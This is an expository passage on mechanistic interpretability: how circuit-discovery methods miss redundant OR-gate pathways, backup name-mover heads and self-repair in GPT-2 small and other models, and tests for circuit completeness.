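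Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older pruning methods they adapted for finding circuits. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that sets how much of each component to keep, then rounds every entry to 0 or 1. Head importance scoring uses gradients to rank components and keeps the highest-ranked ones. ACDC and subnetwork probing each found one of the two heads. Head importance scoring found neither, as one would expect from a gradient of zero. Subnetwork probing also included some unnecessary nodes, and Conmy and colleagues were unsure why.

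Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with almost the same toy model and newer methods. They kept ACDC and added edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the gradient shortcut to edges, and Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, which learns a mask over edges. They also built AND and additive versions of the gate. All three methods found both inputs of the AND gate and both inputs of the additive one. Only the OR gate caused trouble:

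| Method | How it selects | Inputs of the OR gate found |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | deletes edges one at a time | one, in both experiments |
| Subnetwork probing | learns a mask over components | one |
| Edge Pruning | learns a mask over edges | one |
| Head importance scoring | ranks components by gradient | none |
| EAP | ranks edges by gradient | none |

The search order in ACDC and the mask's starting values in Edge Pruning determined which input of the OR gate survived. Like single ablation, EAP failed because it scores each edge with all the others intact. All three methods found both inputs when Chen and colleagues ran them in the denoising direction, which a later section describes.

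These experiments confirm the arithmetic, but they don't show how often the problem occurs in trained models, because the researchers put the OR gate there. In a related point, Conmy and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "many easy fixes exist" for the toy problem, but that the priority should be explaining real language models, where it was less clear which improvements would help most. They cited follow-up work in which gradient scores for edges were very effective at finding circuits but no better at finding OR gates.

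That seems a reasonable priority, but the cited success is weak evidence that missed OR inputs don't matter. Researchers usually judge these methods by how faithful the circuit is, which a missing OR input doesn't affect, or by how well it matches a circuit found by hand. Conmy and colleagues warn that the hand-found circuits probably miss some important edges.

### Why a better search can still keep only one edge

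Edge Pruning also keeps only one of A and B, even though it adjusts all the masks together and could in principle detect that they do the same job. It does so because keeping one is the best solution to its optimization problem. Its result therefore can't be explained by committing too early, the usual weakness of greedy search, although that seems to explain ACDC's mistake.

Bhaskar and colleagues give each edge a mask value $z$ between 0 and 1. If $y$ is the value that the edge carries on the normal prompt and $\tilde{y}$ its value on the corrupted prompt, the reader receives

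$$z\,y + (1 - z)\,\tilde{y}.$$

Training changes only the masks, not the model's weights. It is meant to lower the circuit's KL divergence from the full model while pushing the circuit towards a target sparsity. At the end, a cutoff such as 0.5 turns every mask value into 0 or 1.

A simplified version of this objective adds a fixed penalty for each edge to the damage that the circuit does. With a penalty of 0.1 and the gates from the previous section, the total costs are:

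| Edges kept | OR | AND | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Keeping both edges is best for the AND and additive gates, but keeping one is best for the OR gate, because the second edge adds a penalty of 0.1 without making the circuit more faithful. This holds even if the penalty is tiny. The two one-edge circuits score the same, so the choice between them depends on something irrelevant to the model's computation, such as the starting values of the masks.

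Chen and colleagues generalise this to circuits with many gates. They show that the smallest set of edges with the best possible faithfulness contains every edge of each AND or additive gate and any one edge of each OR gate. Adding a missing AND or additive edge makes the circuit more faithful, while adding another OR edge only makes it larger. Their argument assumes exact gates that connect directly to the output, and real components will fit these categories less exactly.

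The result also implies that a model can have many equally good circuits. A model with ten separate two-input OR gates would have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, smallest faithful circuits. Reporting one of them as "the" circuit would be an arbitrary choice, even if the search was perfect.

The same conclusion follows from a more general analysis by Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They study a greedy search that deletes a component whenever the remaining circuit still passes a fixed test of faithfulness. They call the test monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes can never make it fail. If the test is monotonic, one greedy pass always ends in a circuit that would fail the test if any group of its components were removed.

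Without monotonicity, the search can stop too soon. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three components that output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, which the model combines by exclusive or. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the result is $x_2$. Removing any one component gives the wrong answer, but removing both copies of $x_1$ still gives the right answer. A search that removes one component at a time would therefore keep all three.

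Greedy search can leave a circuit too large, a defect that testing groups of components would fix. With an OR gate, however, the search has already found a smallest possible circuit, so even an exhaustive search for the smallest faithful circuit would return only A or only B.

Hadad and colleagues also define a blocking set, which is a group of components whose removal makes every circuit unfaithful, whatever else the circuit contains. In the OR gate, A and B together form a blocking set, but neither does alone. With a monotonic test, the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set, so here it needs only A or B. A researcher could look for redundancy in the blocking sets themselves, although Hadad and colleagues use them to make circuits smaller. Finding the sets requires removing components in groups, and in their experiments on small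 image classifiers they tried groups of up to three.

This makes progress in circuit discovery harder to interpret. On a varied set of IOI prompts, Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's, at the same faithfulness. Edge Pruning may have left out more irrelevant edges or more duplicates, and we can't tell which from size and faithfulness alone.

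### Different circuits for the same task in Pythia models

If searches often involve choosing between interchangeable edges, repeated searches should produce different circuits that work equally well. Makou and colleagues found this pattern in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, all from the openly released Pythia family.

In Makou and colleagues' main task, the model sees five random tokens, a target token, ten distracting tokens, and then the first five tokens again, and has to predict the target. They drew the tokens from four bands based on how common each token was in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions, with fresh prompts each time, which gave 15 circuits per model and 75 in total.

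The circuits differed a lot, especially in the larger models. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same condition, compared with 68–73% in the smallest. Circuits from different frequency bands differed slightly more than circuits from the same band, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the models process rare and common words by different mechanisms.

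However, the circuits did nearly the same job. When Makou and colleagues tested circuits on prompts from another run in the same condition, each model's circuits averaged between 99.0% and 101.7% of their accuracy on prompts from their own run. Circuits also transferred well between bands on average. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

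The circuits weren't fully interchangeable between bands. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

They also checked that their tests could detect a difference in mechanism. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt, and confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules. In all six, ACDC found circuits that overlapped little between the rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This result makes it more likely that the frequency bands share a mechanism.

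Bhaskar and colleagues found something similar when they used learned masks on CodeLlama-13B, a much larger model. They extracted one circuit for prompts with instructions and another for prompts with examples. The two circuits had 62.7% of the smaller one's edges in common, and each performed well on the other kind of prompt.

These results show that whether a circuit includes a particular edge can depend partly on chance, and that two different circuits need not reflect different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues explain this by redundancy. If several routes are available, a greedy search has to pick one, and a small difference between prompts can change which one it picks. But their experiments don't establish that the models contain OR gates, for at least two reasons.

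An exact OR gate wouldn't produce this kind of variation between runs if ACDC visited the edges in the same order every time. Deleting the first of two exact duplicates doesn't change the output, whatever the prompts are, so ACDC would delete the same one in every run. A perfectly redundant pathway could therefore be missing from all 75 circuits, and running ACDC again on new prompts would never reveal it. The edges that appear in some runs but not others are more likely to be those whose effect is close to the threshold. They may be partly redundant, but they may also be weak additive edges.

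The other reason comes from an experiment in which Makou and colleagues removed a circuit's edges from the full model and kept everything else. Accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the rest. If the model had a second working pathway that shared no edges with the circuit, it should still have given some right answers. The result is therefore evidence against complete duplicates that run from input to output, but it doesn't rule out smaller OR gates. In the example with two pathways, the surviving circuit includes the edge from C to the output. Removing that circuit would cut C off from the output even though the A pathway still reached C.

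Makou and colleagues accept that they haven't shown that the models themselves contain several independent pathways. They write that showing this would require targeted ablation of several circuits. For instance, one could take two circuits for the same task and remove from the full model only the edges unique to each. If removing either set did little damage but removing both did a lot, the two sets would be substitutes. If the damage from removing both was just the sum of the damage from removing each, ACDC would have been choosing among weak edges that each made a small, separate contribution.

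## Backup heads in language models: the name-mover case and its limits

Two groups of attention heads help GPT-2 small with indirect object identification (IOI). Removing either group reduces the model's logit margin by about a tenth, while removing both reduces it by half. The heads in one group are known as backups, and they are the best-documented case of redundancy in a language model. However, about half of the compensation comes from heads outside that group, and some repair in other models comes from no particular component.

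### How the backup heads turned up

Wang and colleagues traced their IOI circuit backwards from the output, so they began with the heads that affect the margin directly. They replaced each head's output with its value on a prompt with three unrelated names, but only along routes to the output that bypass other attention heads. Replacing L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 lowered the margin a lot. At the last token of the prompt, these heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. Replacing L10H7 or L11H10 raised the margin. These two heads also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to, which makes them negative name movers.

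Most types of head in the circuit came in several copies. To check for copies they had missed, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the margin fell by only 5%. They then repeated the search for heads with direct influence on the output, this time in the damaged model, and found new ones. They called the eight with the largest influence backup name movers.

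Only four of the eight heads behaved much like name movers in the undamaged model. Of the others, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subject of each clause. Wang and colleagues chose the cutoff of eight, so the ninth head may not have been very different.

"Interpretability in the Wild" chose its eight backup heads by ranking heads by their influence after the three name movers (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) were knocked out, not by how much that influence had grown. A head could therefore qualify without reacting to the knockout, and at least two of the eight probably did. L9H0 and L9H7 are in the same layer as L9H6 and L9H9 and come before L10H0, so they can't read any name mover's output, and the knockout doesn't change what they write.

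### Where the missing contribution comes from

Gong and colleagues measured the handover in 2026, while testing their scan for backups. They used zero ablation on four sets of 96 prompts and calculated each head's direct contribution, meaning how much its own output adds to the margin. The second-to-last row below is the margin minus all the heads' contributions, so it covers the MLP layers and everything else.

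| Direct contribution to the margin | Normal run | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The name movers supply 2.52 of a margin of 2.57, yet removing them reduces the margin by only 0.28. Other heads compensate for 2.28 of the lost contribution, or about 90%. Slightly more than half of this compensation comes from the 133 heads not on the list of backups.

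Some of those heads are probably backups that the original list left out. Gong and colleagues also looked, without removing anything, for heads that attend to the right name and can copy names but contribute little in the normal run. They found five, three of which were documented backups. The other two were L11H1 and L11H6. The 133 heads also include the two negative name movers, which can raise the margin just by opposing the right name less. One of these, L10H7, was repeatedly among the top eight when Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their direct contribution rose. The total of 1.17 doesn't show how much each kind of head contributes.

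A rise in direct contribution doesn't prove that the model depends on that rise, so Gong and colleagues also blocked it by removing the name movers while holding the eight backups at their outputs from the normal run. This lowered the margin by another 0.57. The backups' direct contribution had risen by 1.11, so the drop was only about half of what one would expect from adding up contributions, probably because other late components adjusted again. Holding eight random heads fixed lowered the margin by 0.27 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.37, this comparison is too noisy to support a firm conclusion.

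The joint removals give the clearest evidence of redundancy:

| Heads removed | Sum of the single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together does almost twice as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, whereas for random sets of the same size the damage roughly equals that sum. The excess appears only when the removed set includes heads from both groups. A researcher who suspected redundancy among the three name movers and removed only those would measure 0.28 against a predicted 0.30 and conclude that they were not redundant.

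Testing heads one at a time also understates the importance of the name movers. Removing a single name mover lowers the margin by only about 0.10 on average, although together they produce nearly all of it. Removing a single backup head lowers it by about 0.05, so a cutoff of 0.15 would discard a typical head from either group.

### The Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads arose from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step and so favors redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family compensated for ablations despite being trained without dropout. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout could still have contributed to it in GPT-2 small.

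McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers instead of heads, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts, then compared the resulting fall in the logit of the model's top answer with the layer's direct effect on that logit. In most layers and on most prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation also removes whatever later layers used from the ablated layer's output.

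McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to two kinds of change downstream. When they ablated an attention layer, one later attention layer often increased its contribution, while most of the others barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The second change was in the late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, an effect they call erasure. These layers lowered it less after the ablation of an attention layer that promoted the answer.

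In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was also fairly regular. It was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where the direct effect of the ablated layer explained 92% of the variance in how much later layers compensated. Almost all of the compensation there came from reduced erasure, and hardly any came from attention layers taking over the ablated layer's function.

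It isn't clear why a model would learn to do any of this, since nobody ablates its layers in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would reward robustness as dropout does.

### Repair without a backup

Reduced erasure also happens in GPT-2 small. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7, one of the two negative name movers, which suppresses a token that the model is already about to predict. If the name movers have written "Mary" into the residual stream, L10H7 lowers the logit of "Mary". When the name movers are ablated, L10H7 subtracts less, so the margin partly recovers.

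Rushing and Nanda (2024) give a numerical example in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. An early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$, so the net effect is $0.3x$. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The early component looks 70% redundant, although no other component can perform its function.

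Rushing and Nanda wanted to know whether repair also happens on ordinary text. They ablated the attention heads of Pythia-1B one at a time, over a million tokens from its training data, and did similar experiments on other models. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that doesn't show up in the output:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

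If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Rushing and Nanda found that many heads in later layers showed self-repair in every model family they tried, but it was rarely complete. It also varied a lot from token to token for the same head, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

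Some of it turned out not to come from components at all. In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer showed repair, though no attention or MLP layer comes after them. The cause is the rescaling before the logits, known as LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more:

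$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5 because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda looked at the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models, they estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. They had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get a usable average, and they treat the figure as a rough indication that the effect exists.

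Rescaling should matter less for the IOI margin than for a single logit, because it changes a value in proportion to its size. The same 2% increase adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only 0.05 to a margin of 2.57. Gong and colleagues tested this directly by fixing the rescaling at its normal values. With the name movers removed, the backups' effects still grew by 81% of the original amount, so rescaling explains little of the growth.

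Rushing and Nanda also found erasure in individual neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in its layer often made up for at least 10% of what one ablated head had contributed. Most of these neurons worked against the right token in the normal run and did so less after the ablation. The neurons involved varied by prompt, so a list of backup neurons from one prompt would be a poor guide to those in another. For the Pythia-160M head they examined most closely, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of tokens.

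### How closely this matches an OR gate

If we treat the three name movers as one input and the eight backups as the other, the IOI figures look a lot like a leaky OR gate. The margin is 2.57 with both groups, 2.29 without the name movers, 2.27 without the backups and 1.27 with neither. Removing both groups therefore lowers the margin by 1.30. Removing only the name movers causes 22% of that drop, and removing only the backups causes 23%. In the earlier example with two inputs of 0.8 and a cap of 1, removing either input caused 20% of the joint drop.

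The mechanism, however, differs from that of the ReLU gate. In the gate, A and B each send the same values whatever happens to the other, and the component that reads them can use only a limited amount. Nothing limits the margin in this way, so, apart from the rescaling, removing two heads with fixed outputs would do additive damage. The redundancy exists because later heads change their output when the name movers are removed. These later heads are backups rather than parallel copies, though they are not fully dormant, since the eight of them already contribute 0.57 in the normal run.

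Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain why the later heads change. They suggest that many heads can move names, and that the first to detect a name that needs moving moves it and writes a signal that this has been done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head moves the name instead. Two observations support this. The backup heads also move names on ordinary text, where they aren't standing in for another head, and they started moving names when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But the model doesn't seem to compensate for losing induction heads or heads that attend to the previous token, so the explanation can't cover every kind of head.

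The backups also respond gradually as the name movers weaken. Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter and measured the damage from ablating a backup at each step. The average damage rose from 0.047 with the name movers at full strength to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and then 0.104 with their outputs removed.

Superadditive damage can arise even without a backup. In Rushing and Nanda's example with $x = 1$, removing the early component lowers the logit by 0.3, removing the eraser raises it by 0.7, and removing both lowers it by 0.3. The joint damage exceeds the sum of the single damages, −0.4, by 0.7, although the two components have opposite effects. We can tell the cases apart by removing the later component second. Removing an eraser then does no further harm, because it has nothing left to erase, whereas removing a real backup does. The eight documented heads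 pass this test as a group. Removing them does 0.30 of damage while the name movers are in place and 1.02 once they are gone.

The OR-gate analogy fits the whole behaviour less well. An OR gate outputs 0 when all its inputs are off, but GPT-2 small keeps half its margin without the eleven heads and still ranks the right name above the wrong one on 71% of prompts. Other parts of the model must also contribute, and these may include further backups.

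How much repair matters for finding circuits depends on the task. Rushing and Nanda, like Heimersheim and Nanda, expect an important head to stand out even when repair hides part of its effect, but they accept that repair can be complete on narrow tasks. IOI is a narrow task, and repair makes up 90% of the loss there, which is close to the complete repair they worry about.

### Whether the backups react to ablation at all

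The studies so far mostly compare a model before and after removing a component. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this comparison has misled people about self-repair. Two data points are not enough to distinguish a component that switches on when another is removed from one that always responds in proportion to its input. They think the component always responds in proportion, and that ablation reveals a connection that is active all the time.

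To test this, they vary the strength of the intervention. They take pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one, and find an important component, which they call the core. If its activation is $a$ on one prompt and $a'$ on the other, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a' - a$, they set the activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 when the core has its normal value, −1 when it has the other prompt's value, and 0 when it is halfway between the two and carries no information about the answer.

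Every ordinary ablation then corresponds to some dose, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose the core's activation is 4 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint is 2.5, and setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −1.67. Zero ablation therefore goes well past removing the information and pushes the model towards the opposite answer. On a pair with activations of 3 and −3, zero ablation gives a dose of 0. Some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw could therefore come from doses that vary between prompts.

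At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measure the contribution $E$ of a later component, which is how much the margin falls when they give that component its value from the partner prompt. They propose that it follows a straight line between doses of −1 and 1:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma$ contributes more as the core's signal weakens and is called a counterweight. A component with a positive slope is called a relay. For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted intercept is about −1.78 and the slope is −1.16, so its contribution is −2.94 in the normal run and −1.78 at a dose of 0. Measuring only the change would show 1.16 of compensation, even though the neuron's contribution to the right answer is negative throughout.

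They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the measured effect and served as the core. Of 81 later neurons and similar small units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at two held-out doses. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. That is far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, probably in part because swapping an activation, unlike deleting it, doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream.

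They then turned to IOI in GPT-2 small, with L9H6 and L9H9 as the core and 300 pairs of prompts that swap the two names. Ten heads in the published circuit come late enough to respond. Seven of them fitted the line, all with negative slopes. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had by far the steepest slope at −0.89, followed by the backup head L11H2 at −0.13. L10H0, which Wang and colleagues counted as a main name mover, also had a negative slope, so it partly compensates for the two core heads.

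This is good evidence against a sudden switch, and it agrees with the steady rise that Gong and colleagues found and the regular response in the Chinchilla model. It is weaker evidence for a straight line, because the held-back doses lay between the fitted ones, and on the true-or-false task a curve through the same three points predicted them better. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their results don't rule out components that are inactive until an ablation. They chose the 81 units because their weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold more widely.

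A negative slope alone doesn't show that a head is a "counterweight". A head that helps in the normal run and helps more when the name movers weaken also has a negative slope, as one would expect of a backup. The eight documented backups add 0.57 to the margin in the normal run, so as a group they don't oppose the right answer, though L10H7 and the Qwen neuron do. The critique therefore applies best to erasure in late MLP layers and to copy suppression, where "repair" is a misleading name for a component having less to oppose.

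The backup heads appear to respond continuously to what the name movers write. This mainly changes how to describe them, since it is hard to justify saying that they are woken or recruited. It also makes comparisons of the repair found in different studies less reliable, because each kind of ablation changes the name movers' output by different amounts. But the excess damage from removing all eleven heads doesn't depend on how the backups respond, so that finding still holds, although another replacement value would give somewhat different figures.

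A standing connection might also make backups easier to find. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues compared what the core heads write with what each of the ten later heads reads, separately for an attention head's three inputs (queries, keys and values). Only the query comparison predicted the size of the slope, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Queries help determine where a head attends, so this result fits the idea that the name movers' output affects where later heads attend. The comparison also uses the model's weights, and Gong and colleagues' impossibility proof doesn't cover methods that do. The correlation is promising, but ten heads from one model are too few to establish a method for finding backups.

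Two documented backups, L10H1 and L10H6, fit this picture less well, because their slopes were too small to distinguish from zero. Yet Gong and colleagues found that L10H6's direct contribution tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21, when they removed all three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues changed only two of the name movers, swapped names instead of deleting outputs, and counted effects that pass through later heads. Any of these differences could explain the discrepancy. But a real switch would also respond to a complete removal but not to moderate changes, so L10H6 would be a good place to look for one.

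## How to tell that a circuit has left a backup out

When A and B feed C through an OR gate, a circuit containing only B and C is perfectly faithful, so running it alone won't show that A is missing. Detecting the omission requires a test that damages the model.

### Removing the same components from the circuit and the model

Wang and colleagues designed their completeness criterion for this case. Let $G$ be the full model, $H$ the circuit and $F$ the average logit margin. They remove a set $K$ of the circuit's components from both and compare the results:

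$$|F(H \setminus K) - F(G \setminus K)|.$$

The circuit is complete if this incompleteness score is small for every possible $K$.

For the OR gate, we can use C's output as $F$. If $K$ is empty, the circuit and the model both output 1 and the score is 0. If $K$ contains only B, the circuit has no working input and outputs 0, while the model still has A and outputs 1, so the score is 1, the largest possible. A circuit that includes both A and B scores 0 for every $K$.

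The criterion also helps with partial redundancy. Suppose the model adds two inputs of 0.8 and caps the sum at 1. A circuit containing only B outputs 0.8, which a researcher might accept as close enough to the model's 1. Removing B from both the circuit and the model reduces the circuit's output to 0 and the model's to 0.8, so the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.8.

It is less clear that a good circuit must include dormant backups. In a critique of these measures, Niels and Iván describe a toy model where one component normally inhibits its backup. A circuit must include both components to pass the measures, and they think one could argue for or against that requirement. Leaving out the backup seems defensible if the aim is only to explain the normal run, but it is harder to defend if the aim is to predict an ablation's effect or to remove the behaviour from the model.

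Niels and Iván also object that the formula counts every unfaithful circuit as incomplete, whatever is wrong with it, because the score with $K$ empty is the faithfulness gap. A circuit can fail because it contains too much. In their example, A performs the task alone, and two other components output +1 and −1, which cancel. A circuit with A and the +1 component gives the wrong answer and fails, but deleting the +1 component makes it complete. A high score therefore doesn't always mean that something is missing. When something is missing, the score doesn't identify it, because the test never adds components to the circuit.

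### Choosing what to remove

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, far too many to test. Wang and colleagues chose a small sample in three ways:

- They drew ten subsets at random. The scores were all small.
- They removed whole classes of heads with the same role, such as all the name movers. These scores were small too.
- They built sets greedily, adding one head at a time to make the score as large as possible. The score reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal margin.

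The circuit looked complete on the first two samples and badly incomplete on the third. The greedy sets were also hard to interpret. One contained two name movers, two induction heads and a head that attends to the previous token, a combination that doesn't suggest any particular missing part.

Random subsets can miss a backup because they usually damage too much. Suppose the circuit contains one of two interchangeable pathways, plus ten components that both pathways need. The gap appears only if $K$ breaks the pathway and spares all ten shared components. A random subset spares them with probability $1/2^{10}$, so fewer than one in a thousand would reveal the missing pathway. In the rest, the circuit and the model both fail and the score is 0. Random subsets should miss fewer backups in the IOI circuit, because most of its stages have several heads.

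Removing a whole class of heads is better if the backup replaces that class, but the researcher must first group the heads correctly.

The greedy search can also miss the worst $K$. Suppose A, B and D each suffice, and the circuit contains A and B but not D. Removing A or B alone changes nothing in the circuit or the model. Only removing both reveals the gap, so the first greedy step does not favour either one. Single ablation misses redundancy for the same reason. Wang and colleagues' search also considered only ten randomly drawn candidates at each step. Their printed algorithm picks the candidate that most changes the circuit's own margin, although their text describes maximising the incompleteness score. The 3.09 is therefore a lower bound on the worst score.

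Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which left out all the backups and negative name movers. The simpler circuit's margin was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit was better. The omission became clear when they removed heads from both the simpler circuit and the full model, either at random or by class, and the full model kept a much higher margin. For example, removing the three name movers leaves the simpler circuit with no heads that copy the right name to the output, while the full model still has its backups.

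The greedy search gave both circuits similarly high scores, so it couldn't show that adding the backups had helped. The milder tests were better for comparing these two circuits, even though they made the larger one look complete. Gong and colleagues later reported that adding the heads their own scan found to an incomplete IOI circuit lowered its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

### Deleting the whole circuit

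The complement test deletes the circuit from the model and checks whether the rest can still do the task. If it can, the circuit must have left something out. This takes less compute than searching over subsets because it needs only one altered model. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) adopted the test in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* because they considered random samples of $K$ unreliable.

The DiscoGP paper used this test on GPT-2 small to compare ACDC with DiscoGP, which learns a mask over the model's edges, its weights or both. Part of DiscoGP's training objective pushes the rest of the model towards random guessing. The tasks were grammatical agreement (choosing "themselves" over "herself" after "Many girls insulted"), IOI, and factual questions such as the capital of Canada. Everything removed was replaced with zeros.

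| Task | ACDC circuit alone | Model without the ACDC circuit | Model without the DiscoGP circuit (edges only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 85.2% | 54.6% | 21.0% |
| IOI | 51.6% | 50.6% | 57.5% |
| Factual questions | 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that patching-based methods such as ACDC miss essential components, because the model still performs adequately without the circuits they find. The reported figures only weakly support this. The agreement and IOI tasks each offer two options, so guessing would score 50%, and the model scores little better than that without ACDC's circuit. On IOI, it scores lower without ACDC's circuit than without DiscoGP's. The clearest sign of a remaining mechanism is on factual questions, where the model scores 5.0% without ACDC's circuit and 0.3% without DiscoGP's, though 5.0% is still very low.

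The stronger evidence against ACDC's circuits is that two of the three fail when run alone. On IOI, neither the circuit nor the rest of the model does much better than guessing, as one would expect if each held some of the inputs to an AND gate. Setting removed edges to zero could also explain the failures, since ACDC chose its circuits using activations from corrupted prompts. Yu and colleagues defend zeros by arguing that patched edges still carry much of the original information. On IOI, the normal and corrupted activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. But a name could account for a small part of a vector and still decide the answer, so the high similarity doesn't settle which replacement is fairer.

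### Why passing doesn't show that a circuit is whole

The smallest fully faithful circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit that passes the complement test instead needs every OR and additive edge, but only one edge from each AND gate.

If a gate has inputs A and B, a circuit that contains only B's edge is incomplete. When the gate is an OR, deleting the circuit leaves A working, so the output stays at 1 and the test reveals the omission. When the gate is an AND, deleting the circuit brings the output to 0, so the circuit passes even though it leaves out A, which is just as necessary for the output.

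This asymmetry matters even when looking only for backups. The complement test requires every OR edge only if, as Chen and colleagues assume, each gate connects directly to the output and the circuit contains no later edge that every input depends on. A real circuit usually contains such an edge, like the one from C to the output, and deleting it cuts off both A and B. The output therefore needs both a working input and a working edge from C, which is an AND structure, so a "circuit" containing only the edge from C to the output would pass the test.

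In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a mask to find one set of edges in GPT-2 that performs IOI, then trained another with a penalty for reusing those edges. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, or 4.1% of their combined edges. Each scored 100% with every other edge set to zero. Yet the model's accuracy was 46.2% with the first set deleted and 45.8% with the second deleted, so both sets passed the complement test.

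The model stops working when the first set is deleted, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 edges remain. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to the second set, or other edges left in the model interfere with it. The training objective also included a term for completeness, so it partly selected for sets that pass the completeness test. Passing the test therefore doesn't rule out another set of edges that can do the task.

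*All Circuits Lead to Rome* distinguishes this from backup heads, saying that several mechanisms support the task in normal operation. That seems hard to establish by running subgraphs alone. A search over about 32,000 edges might find a set that performs IOI when everything else is set to zero, even if the full model doesn't rely on that set.

### Searching again after deleting the circuit

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) extended the complement test by deleting a circuit and then searching the rest of the model for a replacement. They studied whether models predict a living agent, such as "engineer" after "The bridge was inspected by the", or an inanimate cause, such as "storm" after "The bridge was flooded by the".

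In GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, researchers ranked edges by a gradient-based score and took the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the difference between two kinds of prompt. They then deleted that circuit and ran the same search on what was left. The best new circuit recovered between 0.003% and 0.04% of the difference. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked edges, the best new circuit recovered between 1.6% and 5.6%.

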